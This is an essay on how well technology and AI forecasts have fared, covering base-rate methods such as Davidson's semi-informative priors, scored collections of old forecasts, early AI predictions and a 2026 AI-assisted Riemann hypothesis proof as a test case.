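Mathematics has some of the best data, because mathematicians record when they pose a problem and when they solve it. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal describes how AI Impacts, a research group, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. The group estimated the share still open at each age with a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics. This method includes the time that unsolved conjectures have been open so far, which avoids the bias of counting only solved ones.

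A constant hazard rate fitted the data closely, with a half-life of 117 years. That is a yearly chance of about 0.6%, or one in 170, and the formula becomes

chance of a solution within t years = 1 − 2^(−t/117)

This model gives a conjecture a 6% chance of being solved within ten years, 26% within 50 and 45% within 100. It also gives a 10% chance of a solution within 18 years and a 10% chance that one takes more than 389, so a forecaster who names a year is almost certain to be far off. The age of the problem makes no difference in the model, so a conjecture that has been open for a century is as likely to be solved next year as one posed yesterday.

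The rate itself may be wrong. Bergal warns that people may remember old conjectures mainly when somebody has solved them, which would make the rate look higher than it is. Especially hard conjectures may also be more famous, which would make the rate for ordinary ones look lower than it is. And few of the conjectures have been open for very long, so there is little data on how often conjectures are solved after a long time.

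### When failure counts as evidence

AGI has never been built, so there is no past success rate to forecast from. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. After n years without a success, the rule gives a chance of 1 ÷ (n + 2) for the next year. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, began by applying this rule to AGI, which he defined as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He counted from 1956, the usual starting date for AI research. By 2020 there had been 64 years without a success, so the rule gave a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036.

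Davidson thought this far too high, because Laplace's rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The answer also depends on the unit of time. If each month counts as an attempt, the chance of success within the first ten years rises to 99%.

He therefore let the forecaster choose the starting point:

estimated chance next year = 1 ÷ (N + n/v)

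Here 1/N is the chance of success that the forecaster would have given the first year of research, n is the number of failed years so far, and v sets how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson called v the number of virtual successes and preferred a value of 1. The model assumes that the true yearly chance of success never changes. The estimate falls because each failed year makes it more likely that the problem is hard.

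Suppose a forecaster would have given the first year a chance of 1 in 300. After 64 failures, the estimate for the next year is 1 ÷ (300 + 64), or 1 in 364. The chance of failing again is 363/364 in that year, 364/365 in the year after, and so on. Over the 16 years to 2036, nearly everything in the product cancels:

chance of no AGI by 2036 = 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 0.958

That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. Other starting assumptions give very different answers.

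| Chance given to the first year, 1956 | Yearly chance after 64 failures | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 66 | 20% |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 114 | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 164 | 8.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 364 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,064 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 3,064 | 0.5% |

The highest answer is almost 40 times the lowest, although every row uses the same history. The middle column also shows that this history matters little to someone who was doubtful from the beginning, since 64 years of failure lower a first guess of 1 in 1,000 by only 6%. A sceptic who gave AGI a very small chance in 2020 therefore could not have based that estimate on decades of failure, and must have thought from the outset that AGI would take centuries.

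The starting assumption therefore needs support, and Davidson looked for it in four groups of comparable cases. The group he considered most relevant was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 successful efforts, which took a median of 75 years, and used them to make estimates between 1 in 300 and 1 in 50. Mathematical conjectures, which he thought had the best data of the four groups but the least relevance to AGI, gave 1 in 170. Overall, he favored a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as a single figure.

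He also tried measuring attempts by research effort and computing power instead of years. If each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers counts as an attempt, the central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8%, because the field was growing fast. If the attempts are increases in the computing power used to train the largest systems, the estimate is 15%. His overall estimate, which also allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, was 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

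### What critics made of it

Davidson listed several weaknesses in his model. It leaves out how close AI systems are to AGI and how quickly they are improving, which many people would consider the most important evidence. He therefore thought its estimates for the next few years were too high, since the systems of 2021 were far from AGI. A constant yearly chance is also unrealistic, though he found that models with several steps gave similar answers after the first few decades.

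Some people who otherwise like the method worry about its dependence on comparable cases. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a sympathetic explanation, calls the cases and the adjustments for other kinds of attempt the most important part of the framework, and notes that the choice makes a very big difference to the conclusions. A commenter on the article at the forum LessWrong accepted a constant chance as a reasonable simplification, but thought it made no sense to speak of a first attempt at AGI, let alone give it a probability, and called the result useless.

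Davidson has a partial answer to this. A forecaster can start with a longer period, such as a 10% chance of success in the first 20 years, and work backwards to whatever unit the model uses, so nobody has to say what happened in the first attempt. But the forecaster still has to justify the 10%, and a list of 11 successful technologies is weak support because it leaves out the fields that failed. Davidson tried to allow for this by choosing a cautious figure.

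A different comment, on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, suggested that the model puts AGI too far away, using an argument that would apply equally to any fashionable technology. The argument is that interest in the date of AGI keeps growing, so most people who ever ask about it will do so shortly before it arrives. If their number grows exponentially, a typical person asks only about one doubling time before AGI arrives. In 1955, the growing number of people interested in fusion could have used the same argument to conclude that power plants were close.

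The model is most useful as a check on other people's confidence. It gives a reasonable idea of what someone should believe if they know only how long researchers have tried. A forecaster whose estimate is far from the model's should be able to name the evidence that justifies the difference.

### More than one way in

Critics of a proposed technology often examine one design, find a step that will probably fail, and conclude that the technology won't arrive. Gwern's *Technology Forecasting* argues that this makes forecasts too pessimistic, because a technology fails only if every route to it fails. Rutherford's mistake fits this description. But the builders of the first atomic bombs didn't know which way of making fissile material would work, so they funded several at once.

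The arithmetic that protected Moore's law also works when every route is a long shot. Suppose a route has three uncertain steps, each with a 50% chance. Its overall chance is 0.5³, or 12.5%, and a critic who looks only at that route will expect failure. With five independent routes like it,

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − 0.125)⁵ = 49%

But routes often share a step. If all five depend on the same first step, the chance falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.75⁵), or 38%, and adding more routes can never raise it above 50%. Nearly all fusion machine designs, for example, need a wall that survives the neutrons.

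Gwern accepts that pessimism about a single step is sometimes justified, either because the laws of physics rule out the goal or because there is no known way around a bottleneck. As an example, Gwern compares two ways of producing a human genome with chosen traits. One is to select among embryos over many generations, which requires biologists to turn stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and there may be only one workable procedure for that. The other is to build the genome from scratch, and chemists have many ways to join its pieces. Gwern expected building from scratch to arrive first, although embryo selection had a considerable head start.

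A forecaster can use this argument to decide which way to adjust a forecast, but not how far. Some routes to a breakthrough depend on ideas that nobody has had yet, so nobody can count all the routes, and Popper's argument applies fully to those ideas.

### The Riemann hypothesis

These methods can be tested on the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala used as their example of insight in 2012. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

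On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed it.

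The proof needed new ideas. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that the problem would require a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge describes combining two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him in carrying them over to the real problem.

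People had been forecasting the date for years. Metaculus' *Riemann Hypothesis*, an essay written in 2021 for a forecasting platform, tried two base rates. One assumed that the effort spent on the problem had grown by 2% a year. The total effort since 1859 was then about 50 times the effort in 2021, which suggests a yearly chance of 1 in 50 and a median date of 2056. The other used the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them in 21 years, so Laplace's rule gave

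yearly chance per problem = (1 + 1) ÷ (21 × 7 + 2) = 2/149 = 1.3%

and a median date of 2073. The table compares these estimates with later ones, which come from Mowshowitz and from Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

| When made | Forecaster | Central estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Essay, growth of effort | 2056 | −30 years |
| 2021 | Essay, Millennium problems | 2073 | −47 years |
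| 2021 | Metaculus community | 2067 | −41 years |
| July 2026 | Metaculus community | 2040s | −14 to −23 years |
| About October 2026 | Terence Tao | 2050 | −24 years |
| Days before the proof | Metaculus community | 2035 | −9 years |

Every estimate was too late, and none came close to a 30% window. The last row is a little unfair to the forecasters, because many don't update their old entries. Mowshowitz thinks their real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026.

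The base rates look less accurate than they were if judged only by their medians. The essay's two methods gave yearly chances of 1 in 50 and 1 in 75, which implied about a 10% and a 7% chance of a proof by November 2026. Using the half-life of 117 years, Armstrong and Sotala would have estimated an 8% chance of a proof within 14 years. An event with an 8% chance is unusual but not shocking, so the Riemann hypothesis alone would be weak evidence against such models.

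In September 2026, Scientific American reported, OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled another Millennium problem, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. If each of the six open problems had a 1.3% chance of being solved each year, independently of the others, the chance of two or more solutions in the same year would be about 0.3%. The yearly chance had evidently not stayed constant, because mathematicians had acquired a new tool.

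People can also get very different rates from the same problems. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, a commenter on *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved* counted one solution in 500 years of combined waiting and gave a 9% chance of another by 2030. The Metaculus essay's rate gives about 43% for the same six problems and seven years. The commenter seems to have included years before 2000, which biases the rate downwards because the Clay institute chose problems that were still unsolved then.

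Forecasters who paid attention to AI did better, at least on broad questions. In January 2025, the community estimate for Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* was 58%, while the essay's rate would have given about 21%. In November 2025, the estimate for *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, posted on the same site in 2020, was 38%. Both events happened. The estimates' Brier scores are 0.18 and 0.38, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. It was easier to foresee that AI would help to solve some famous problem than to say which one.

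Traders betting on the Riemann hypothesis moved away from the correct outcome, which was a solution by humans and AI working together. On Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, the estimate for that outcome fell from 20% to 8% as the number of traders grew from 16 to 20, while the estimate for "no proof" rose from 75% to 86%. On Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, the price was 5% at one point. These markets were small, though, and traders gain little by correcting the price of an unlikely event.

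People with more recent information still did badly. Williams reports that superforecasters, who have excellent records on earlier questions, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. In August, Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* reported that an Anthropic team had asked Claude to work on the hypothesis and that it quickly gave up. The article gave readers good reason to expect a long wait, but the proof came three months later.

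The one useful warning came only about six weeks before the proof. On October 6 OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems, and Häggström notes that one of them concerned the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result OpenAI announced that day and ends on November 16.

Claude was no better at forecasting its own success. Mowshowitz reproduces an answer in which Claude, unaware of the proof, gave a 0.05% chance of one within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The 117-year half-life gives 0.06% for the same window. However Claude reached its answer, it was about what someone would have said if they had used the base rate and ignored everything AI had done in mathematics that year.

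A second attempt may also have been close to success. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a separate draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, more than 900 pages long and written without AI. Masullo says it is far from ready and has problems. If it holds up, forecasters who thought only about AI will have missed one of the ways the hypothesis could be settled.

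The proof also changed forecasts for other problems. Another Millennium problem, P versus NP, asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answer they can quickly check. Within a week of the announcement, traders in real-money markets raised the chance that somebody would settle it before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low. A forecast based only on how often such problems had been solved in the past could not have changed that much in a week. Traders had changed their minds about what AI could do, so their forecast for an undiscovered proof had become largely a forecast of AI progress.

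## When many forecasts are scored together, which technologies were easier to predict?

Several researchers have taken every technology forecast in an old book or report and counted how many came true. Those who compared fields found that forecasts about computing and communication did better than the rest. This method gives a fairer sample than looking at fusion, Moore's law and the Riemann hypothesis, which are famous partly because forecasts about them did unusually well or badly.

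Nobody appears to have sorted a collection of scored forecasts by whether each technology had a known engineering path at the time, so subject area has to serve as a rough proxy. In the 1960s, for example, computing included both faster chips, which had a known path, and thinking machines, which did not.

### Four collections and their rules

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright published the grades that eight experts had given these innovations on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" He counted an innovation as a success if its average grade was at least "Okay", the second-best grade.

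Fye and three colleagues scored about 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department, using a 30% success window, and published the results in 2013. One of the four, Mullins, later applied the same rule to longer-range forecasts, including many about population and the economy. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a team collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and could check 435 of them.

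Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, assessed 1990s forecasts of ground warfare in 2020. They collected 81 statements from five sources, including a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, and could give partial credit. A technology counted as existing if any developed country had a complete, tested system (readiness level 8), had put one on sale or was using one experimentally. The scientists made their judgments about two years before the forecasts fell due, so a few of the forecasts they marked as failures may have come true by 2020.

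| Collection | Forecasts scored | Success rate | By subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's innovations | 100 | About 45% | Computing and communication about 80%, other fields under about 50% |
| Defense Department set | About 300 | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond | Computers and robots somewhat better |
| Long-range documents | 435 | 35% | Technology 37%, population 41%, economy 19% |
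| Military technology in 2020 | 81 | 76% average credit | Information 87%, physical 65% |

The 76% and the 14% measure different things. Suppose someone forecast in 1996 that a weapon would exist by 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti's judges would give the forecast full credit. Under the 30% rule, the weapon had to appear between about 2013 and 2027, so the forecast would fail for being 15 years too pessimistic. Comparing subjects within one collection is therefore safer than comparing different collections.

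### Information and hardware

The four best-rated innovations in Kahn and Wiener's list were cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and lasers with many uses. All four had a working forerunner in 1967. For example, lasers had existed for seven years, and satellites had been relaying television for five.

Two of the four worst-rated innovations were forms of human hibernation, which nobody knew how to bring about. The other two were nuclear explosives for jobs such as digging and mining, and cheap, reasonably effective defense against ballistic missiles. The lack of a known engineering path doesn't explain these two well, because in 1962 American engineers had already blasted a huge crater in the Nevada desert with a nuclear bomb, and an American missile had intercepted a dummy warhead. But nuclear digging spread fallout,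 and missile defense never became cheap.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) accepted Albright's grades and estimated the probabilities the two had in mind. Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. For a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, they would accept odds of up to about five to one, or 83%, so Muehlhauser inferred that they gave each of the 100 main innovations a probability above 83%.

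If they gave each one 90% and 45% came true, their average Brier score was

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

They would have scored 0.25 by giving every innovation a 50% chance. Muehlhauser points out that they would still have been overconfident even if a "great likelihood" meant something like 65–90%.

The military forecasts show a similar split between information and hardware, with more detail.

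| Category | Average credit | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 | Information |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 | Information |
| Command and control | 0.81 | Information |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 | Physical |
| Protection | 0.67 | Physical |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 | Physical |
| Weapons for visible targets | 0.50 | Physical |

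Forecasts did better in every information category than in any physical one. Kott and Perconti first counted a forecast as right if it earned at least half credit. By that standard, 36 of the 38 information forecasts were right, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones (p = 0.004). When they required more than half credit, the counts fell to 32 and 27, and the difference was still significant (p = 0.035).

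The gap is probably real, but some forecasts were easier to get right than others. One forecaster expected armies to use computers widely on the battlefield. Another predicted that multispectral sensors, which record several bands of light, would be available, but satellites had already carried them since 1972.

The lowest-scoring category has a different problem: four of its nine statements conflict. Two rule out laser weapons and electromagnetic guns on ground or air platforms, while two others put such weapons on aircraft. One statement in each pair was almost certain to fail, which pulls the category's score toward 0.5 whatever engineers achieved. This barely affects the overall comparison. If one statement in each pair succeeded, leaving out all four would raise the physical average only from 0.65 to about 0.67.

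### Method, horizon and the choice of documents

Fye and colleagues tested nine features of a forecast and found that only its method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods, and when they had shorter horizons. They also noticed that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but they could not explain why from their data.

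Mullins found a similar advantage for quantitative methods. Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for forecasts from expert panels. Simple trends also beat experts at forecasting energy costs.

The comparison of forecasting methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost all the expert forecasts came from a single report, published by the RAND Corporation in 1964. The trend forecasts came from three documents. In NASA's *Outlook for Space*, 19 of 28 forecasts were right, compared with 17 of 40 in a United Nations study of city populations and 2 of 10 in a United Nations study of agriculture. The comparison is therefore largely between a few groups of authors writing about different subjects.

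The choice of documents also affects the success rate for technology forecasts, which was 37%, far above the 14% that Fye and colleagues had found for forecasts looking more than ten years ahead. Two NASA documents supplied 65 forecasts, of which 34 succeeded. If all of these counted as technology, only 13 of the other 63 technology forecasts succeeded, or 21%. NASA's forecasters were writing about equipment that their own agency might build, and many of its parts, such as sensors and data links, were information technology. Their success therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the idea that information technology is easier to predict than hardware.

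Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every method beats guessing. Experts succeeded less often than that, so the figures do not support the conclusion for them. Mullins assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing, then tested for strong evidence against that assumption. Failing to find such evidence does not show that experts beat guessing.

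Mullins's most surprising result is that distance made no difference. Success rates were 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for those 11 to 20 years ahead and 37% for longer ones, after the removal of a few extreme errors. But a 30% window gets wider as the horizon gets longer. The calculation for a random guess assumes that an event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, so a guess for year t has a chance of

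(1 + 2 × 0.3 × t) ÷ 59

A guess would succeed 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at 30 years. The ten-year forecasts succeeded almost three times as often as a guess, and 30-year forecasts would have to succeed far more than 37% of the time to match that ratio. So the length of the forecast probably did affect accuracy, but the scoring rule hid the effect.

The finding that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late needs a similar correction. Of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, Mullins could calculate an error in years only for the 236 whose events had happened. Some of the other 187 had predicted that a situation would stay the same, and the analysts did not look for a date when those failed. Others concerned events that had still not happened, so the average leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts, such as any for fusion power.

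### Experts on rockets, genes and thinking machines

Differences between authors matter less when the same study covers several technologies. Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), the source of most of Mullins's expert forecasts, did this on a large scale. It describes an early use of the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Eighty-two people took part, in six panels, over four rounds about two months apart. For many events, each expert estimated the year by which the chance of success would reach 50%, and Gordon and Helmer reported the median.

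They listed the events in order of median date, so the dates they gave for a few events also limit the possible dates for those in between. The last two rows below come from their picture of the world in 2000.

| Forecast in 1964 | Expected | Path in 1964 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New organs from transplants or prosthetics | By 1975 | Known | Kidney transplants already under way, first heart transplant in 1967 |
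| Automatic language translators | By 1975 | Ideas missing | Crude systems in the 1970s, good ones in the 2010s |
| A central data store with wide access | 1975–1983 | Known | Online databases in the 1970s, the Web in 1991 |
| X-ray or gamma-ray lasers | 1983–2000 | Partly known | X-ray laser in 1984 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1983–2000 | Principle known | Not yet |
| Affordable control of regional weather | 1983–2000 | Ideas missing | Not yet |
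| Correcting some inherited defects by altering genes | 2000 | Ideas missing | First clear success reported in 2000 |
| Robots doing many menial jobs | By 2000 | Partly known | Few outside factories by 2000 |
| Sophisticated machines with a high IQ | By 2000 | Ideas missing | Not by 2000, language models in the 2020s |

The sorting in the third column is only illustrative, because it is easy to call a path known after somebody has followed it, and nine items are too few to calculate a success rate. Still, the two items with the clearest path arrived roughly on time, and most of those that needed new ideas did not. Gene therapy was an exception, because the panel's median forecast was almost exactly right even though nobody in 1964 could cut and join genes. Biologists learned to do that in the early 1970s.

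That may have been luck, because the panels' dates could shift by decades. When Gordon and Helmer first asked about drugs that change personality, the median date was 2050. After they reworded the question and showed the experts one another's reasons, the median fell to 2000 and then to 1983. The range for gene therapy also narrowed, from 1982–2033 to 1990–2010, although nobody had learned anything new about genes. Gordon and Helmer attributed at least part of the narrowing to clearer wording.

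The space panel's results show how much funding can help a forecast. Its members agreed closely about events they expected within 15 years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable for spaceflight. Astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969. A permanent lunar base and a landing on Mars were further down the panel's list, and neither has happened. These are harder than a short visit to the Moon, but they rely on many of the same rocket principles. In 1964 Congress was paying for the Moon landing, but nobody had committed money to the other two.

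### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks, who had worked in AI and robotics for 42 years, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In the latest annual review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up well but had been a little too optimistic overall. In an update later that year, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) settled seven more predictions early and counted 19 still open.

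| Prediction in 2018 | Brooks's date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a big US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service resembled this by 2024, with remote human help |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | Not before 2027 | Less than 8.5% in 2025 |
| A "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023–2027 | Large language models in 2023 |
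| A conversational agent with long-term context in general use | 2025 | Brooks judged himself too optimistic |
| People reach orbit on an American rocket | By 2021 | SpaceX in 2020 |
| A second American company does the same | By 2022 | Boeing in 2024 |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | 2022–2026 | Not yet, both companies had paused flights |
| Cargo lands on Mars for later human use | Not before 2026 | Not yet |

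Many of these predictions set only an earliest date, which makes them easy to get right in a field where projects run late. In his first review, Brooks (2019) explained that he would mark "not before 2019" as entirely accurate if the event had not happened by the end of 2018. Under that rule, a prediction that electric cars would not reach 30% of sales before 2027 would be correct even if they took until 2050. Predictions with deadlines are harder to get right. Brooks's table has four for human spaceflight, and two came true, a private company's next crewed suborbital launch by 2018 and a crewed orbital launch on an American rocket by 2021. Of the other two, one was off by two years and one is about to miss its deadline.

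Brooks's scoring of driverless taxis is debatable. He accepts that Waymo's service looked and felt like the one he had predicted for 2032 at the earliest. He does not count it because remote staff sometimes tell the cars what to do, and in 2018 everyone took "driverless" to mean that no human would help. That fairly describes what companies had promised, but a passenger who ordered a car with nobody in it would probably say the service had arrived eight years early. He was also strict about the conversational agent. He says language models remember only the current conversation, but by 2025 some chatbots could store notes from earlier ones.

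Brooks still did much better than the people building the cars. He tracks 20 predictions about self-driving vehicles that industry executives made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those came true. Self-driving cars are largely a software problem, so these failures are evidence against a general rule that computing is easy to forecast.

The Falcon 9 rocket, by contrast, flew far more often than he says he foresaw, though he had made no forecast about it. It had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, a growth rate of about 38% a year. He also did not foresee language models. He correctly predicted that something would succeed deep learning as the big idea in AI and that researchers had already published work on it, but he had no idea what it would be. Popper's argument allows for forecasts like this, which don't specify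 the new idea.

### What the scores leave out

Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study to find out how far a grantmaker should trust long-range forecasts, but in a 2019 essay for his foundation, Open Philanthropy, he concluded that one can learn very little from such collections of forecasts.

Vague wording is one reason. Gordon and Helmer's panel forecast a central data store with "wide access", which could mean thousands, millions or billions of users, and each reading puts its arrival in a different decade. The panel also expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984. Armies had been using the bazooka since 1942, so Mullins's analysts suspected that they had misunderstood the forecast.

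Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Kott and Perconti made this worse by turning statements such as "it is possible, if sufficient progress is made" into flat predictions that the technology would be available.

The main weakness in the comparison between computing and other subjects is the lack of a baseline. A forecaster can get a high score by choosing easy questions, and large companies were already buying computers when Kahn and Wiener predicted that business would use them everywhere. To measure skill, someone would have had to ask ordinary educated people the same questions in 1967, or extend the existing trends by a simple rule. Nobody did this for Kahn and Wiener's list, and Muehlhauser did not find Mullins's random-guess baseline a convincing substitute.

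He also noted that forecasters had little reason to be careful, since hardly anyone planned to check their answers. He added that no researcher had assigned methods or subjects at random, so a difference in accuracy could have come from the people, the questions or the period.

None of the four success rates counts inventions that forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their work, because an army can suffer as much from a weapon it did not expect as from one that never arrives. This omission also favors fields that depend on breakthroughs, because experts who predict only safe, incremental steps can score well while missing the most important advances.

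### A known path, a steady trend or a cheaper machine?

Computing forecasts may have done well because engineers already knew what to build. Kahn and Wiener's best-rated innovations fit this explanation, and so do the NASA programs, which had shorter delays when they started with more mature technology. Gordon and Helmer's panels also did much better with the data store than with language translators or high-IQ machines. All three are computing technologies, but not all had a known engineering path. Three items are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that the 80% success rate for computing and communication should not be applied to AI, for which scored surveys of researchers are more direct evidence.

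Albright thought instead that people in 1967 could forecast computers and communication equipment accurately to 2000 because they could already see both getting steadily better and cheaper, as in Moore's law. His explanation overlaps with the first. A product must exist before anyone can measure its improvement, so a technology with a long trend usually has a known path as well. But a technology can have a known path without a trend. Engineers knew how to dig with nuclear bombs, for example, and forecasters still had no trend of bombs getting cheaper and cleaner from which to estimate when customers would want them.

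Physical systems may also be harder to forecast because they cost more to build and test. Kott and Perconti's rule removed part of this difference by requiring only one working system, not a fleet, and a gap of 22 percentage points remained. But someone still had to pay for that one system. For example, one of their forecasts was for a combat vehicle that hovers close to the ground. If no army had built one by 2020, the judges could not tell whether engineers had failed or generals had not wanted it.

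Brooks's examples suggest that the number of chances to try again may matter more than whether a product is software or hardware. SpaceX launches the Falcon 9 more than three times a week and typically flies each booster over 20 times, so its engineers get feedback almost as regularly as a chip factory does. Developers of self-driving cars can copy their software for almost nothing, but a mistake on the road can kill someone, so they have to expand one city at a time.

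A researcher could test these explanations against each other, because Kott and Perconti print all 81 of their statements. The researcher would grade each statement on how mature the technology was in the 1990s, whether it had a measured trend and how much a trial cost, then see which of these best predicted success. The 38 information forecasts would help little, since only two received less than half credit. Most of the evidence would have to come from the 43 physical forecasts, 13 of which received less than half credit.

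## How accurate have forecasts of AI been?

People have published dates for advances in AI since the 1950s, and the direction of their errors has changed. The famous early forecasters expected thinking machines far too soon. Since about 2016, particular achievements in mathematics, language and programming have more often come sooner than forecasters expected. Forecasts of what AI would do in the world, such as driving taxis or replacing radiologists, have still often been too early.

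### Simon, Minsky and the first forecasts

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years later than Simon's forecast allowed. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress by 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

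Some of the most quoted forecasts are weaker evidence than these. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original texts of early AI predictions and found that later writers had often exaggerated the hype. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, within 20 years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that he was forecasting human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon said that people would keep an economic advantage in many jobs. This reading is generous, because Simon expected people to keep working only because machines would be relatively better at other things. He still predicted that machines would be capable of doing all human work by 1980, and they weren't.

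Another commonly cited example is a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quotes Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and says that a robot that could barely get down a corridor was nearly ready to explore the Moon. Minsky later said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who estimated four to 400 years, a range so wide that it was unlikely to be wrong.

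Most researchers were more cautious than the famous optimists. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. It had not arrived by 2022, when the 50 years ended, so only the last group was right.

Armstrong and Sotala looked for patterns in a larger sample. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had searched the literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Of the 62 expert timelines, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert timelines (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nothing in the data suggested that expertise helped. They also tested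 a joke that people predict AI for the end of their own lives, and found that only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Their conclusion needs qualifying because about two thirds of the expert timelines fell outside the most common range, and many of the predicted dates had not passed by 2012. Resembling failed predictions is a bad sign, but it doesn't show that a forecast is wrong. The sample was also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in the collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer, Alexander Kruel, questioned in 2011 and 2012. The database is therefore good evidence that these people had no reliable method, but much weaker evidence of what AI researchers in general believed.

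### What researchers expected in 2016

Later surveys asked about tasks as well as human-level AI, which makes their forecasts much easier to score. In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, surveyed leading researchers on 32 milestones, and 352 replied. For each milestone, they gave the year by which they thought AI had a 50% chance of reaching it.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the researchers' median answers in 2023 and was amazed by how good they were. By his count, they had been too pessimistic about six milestones and too optimistic about six, and only one result fell outside their 90% range. That verdict is now out of date, because AI has since reached two of the hardest milestones.

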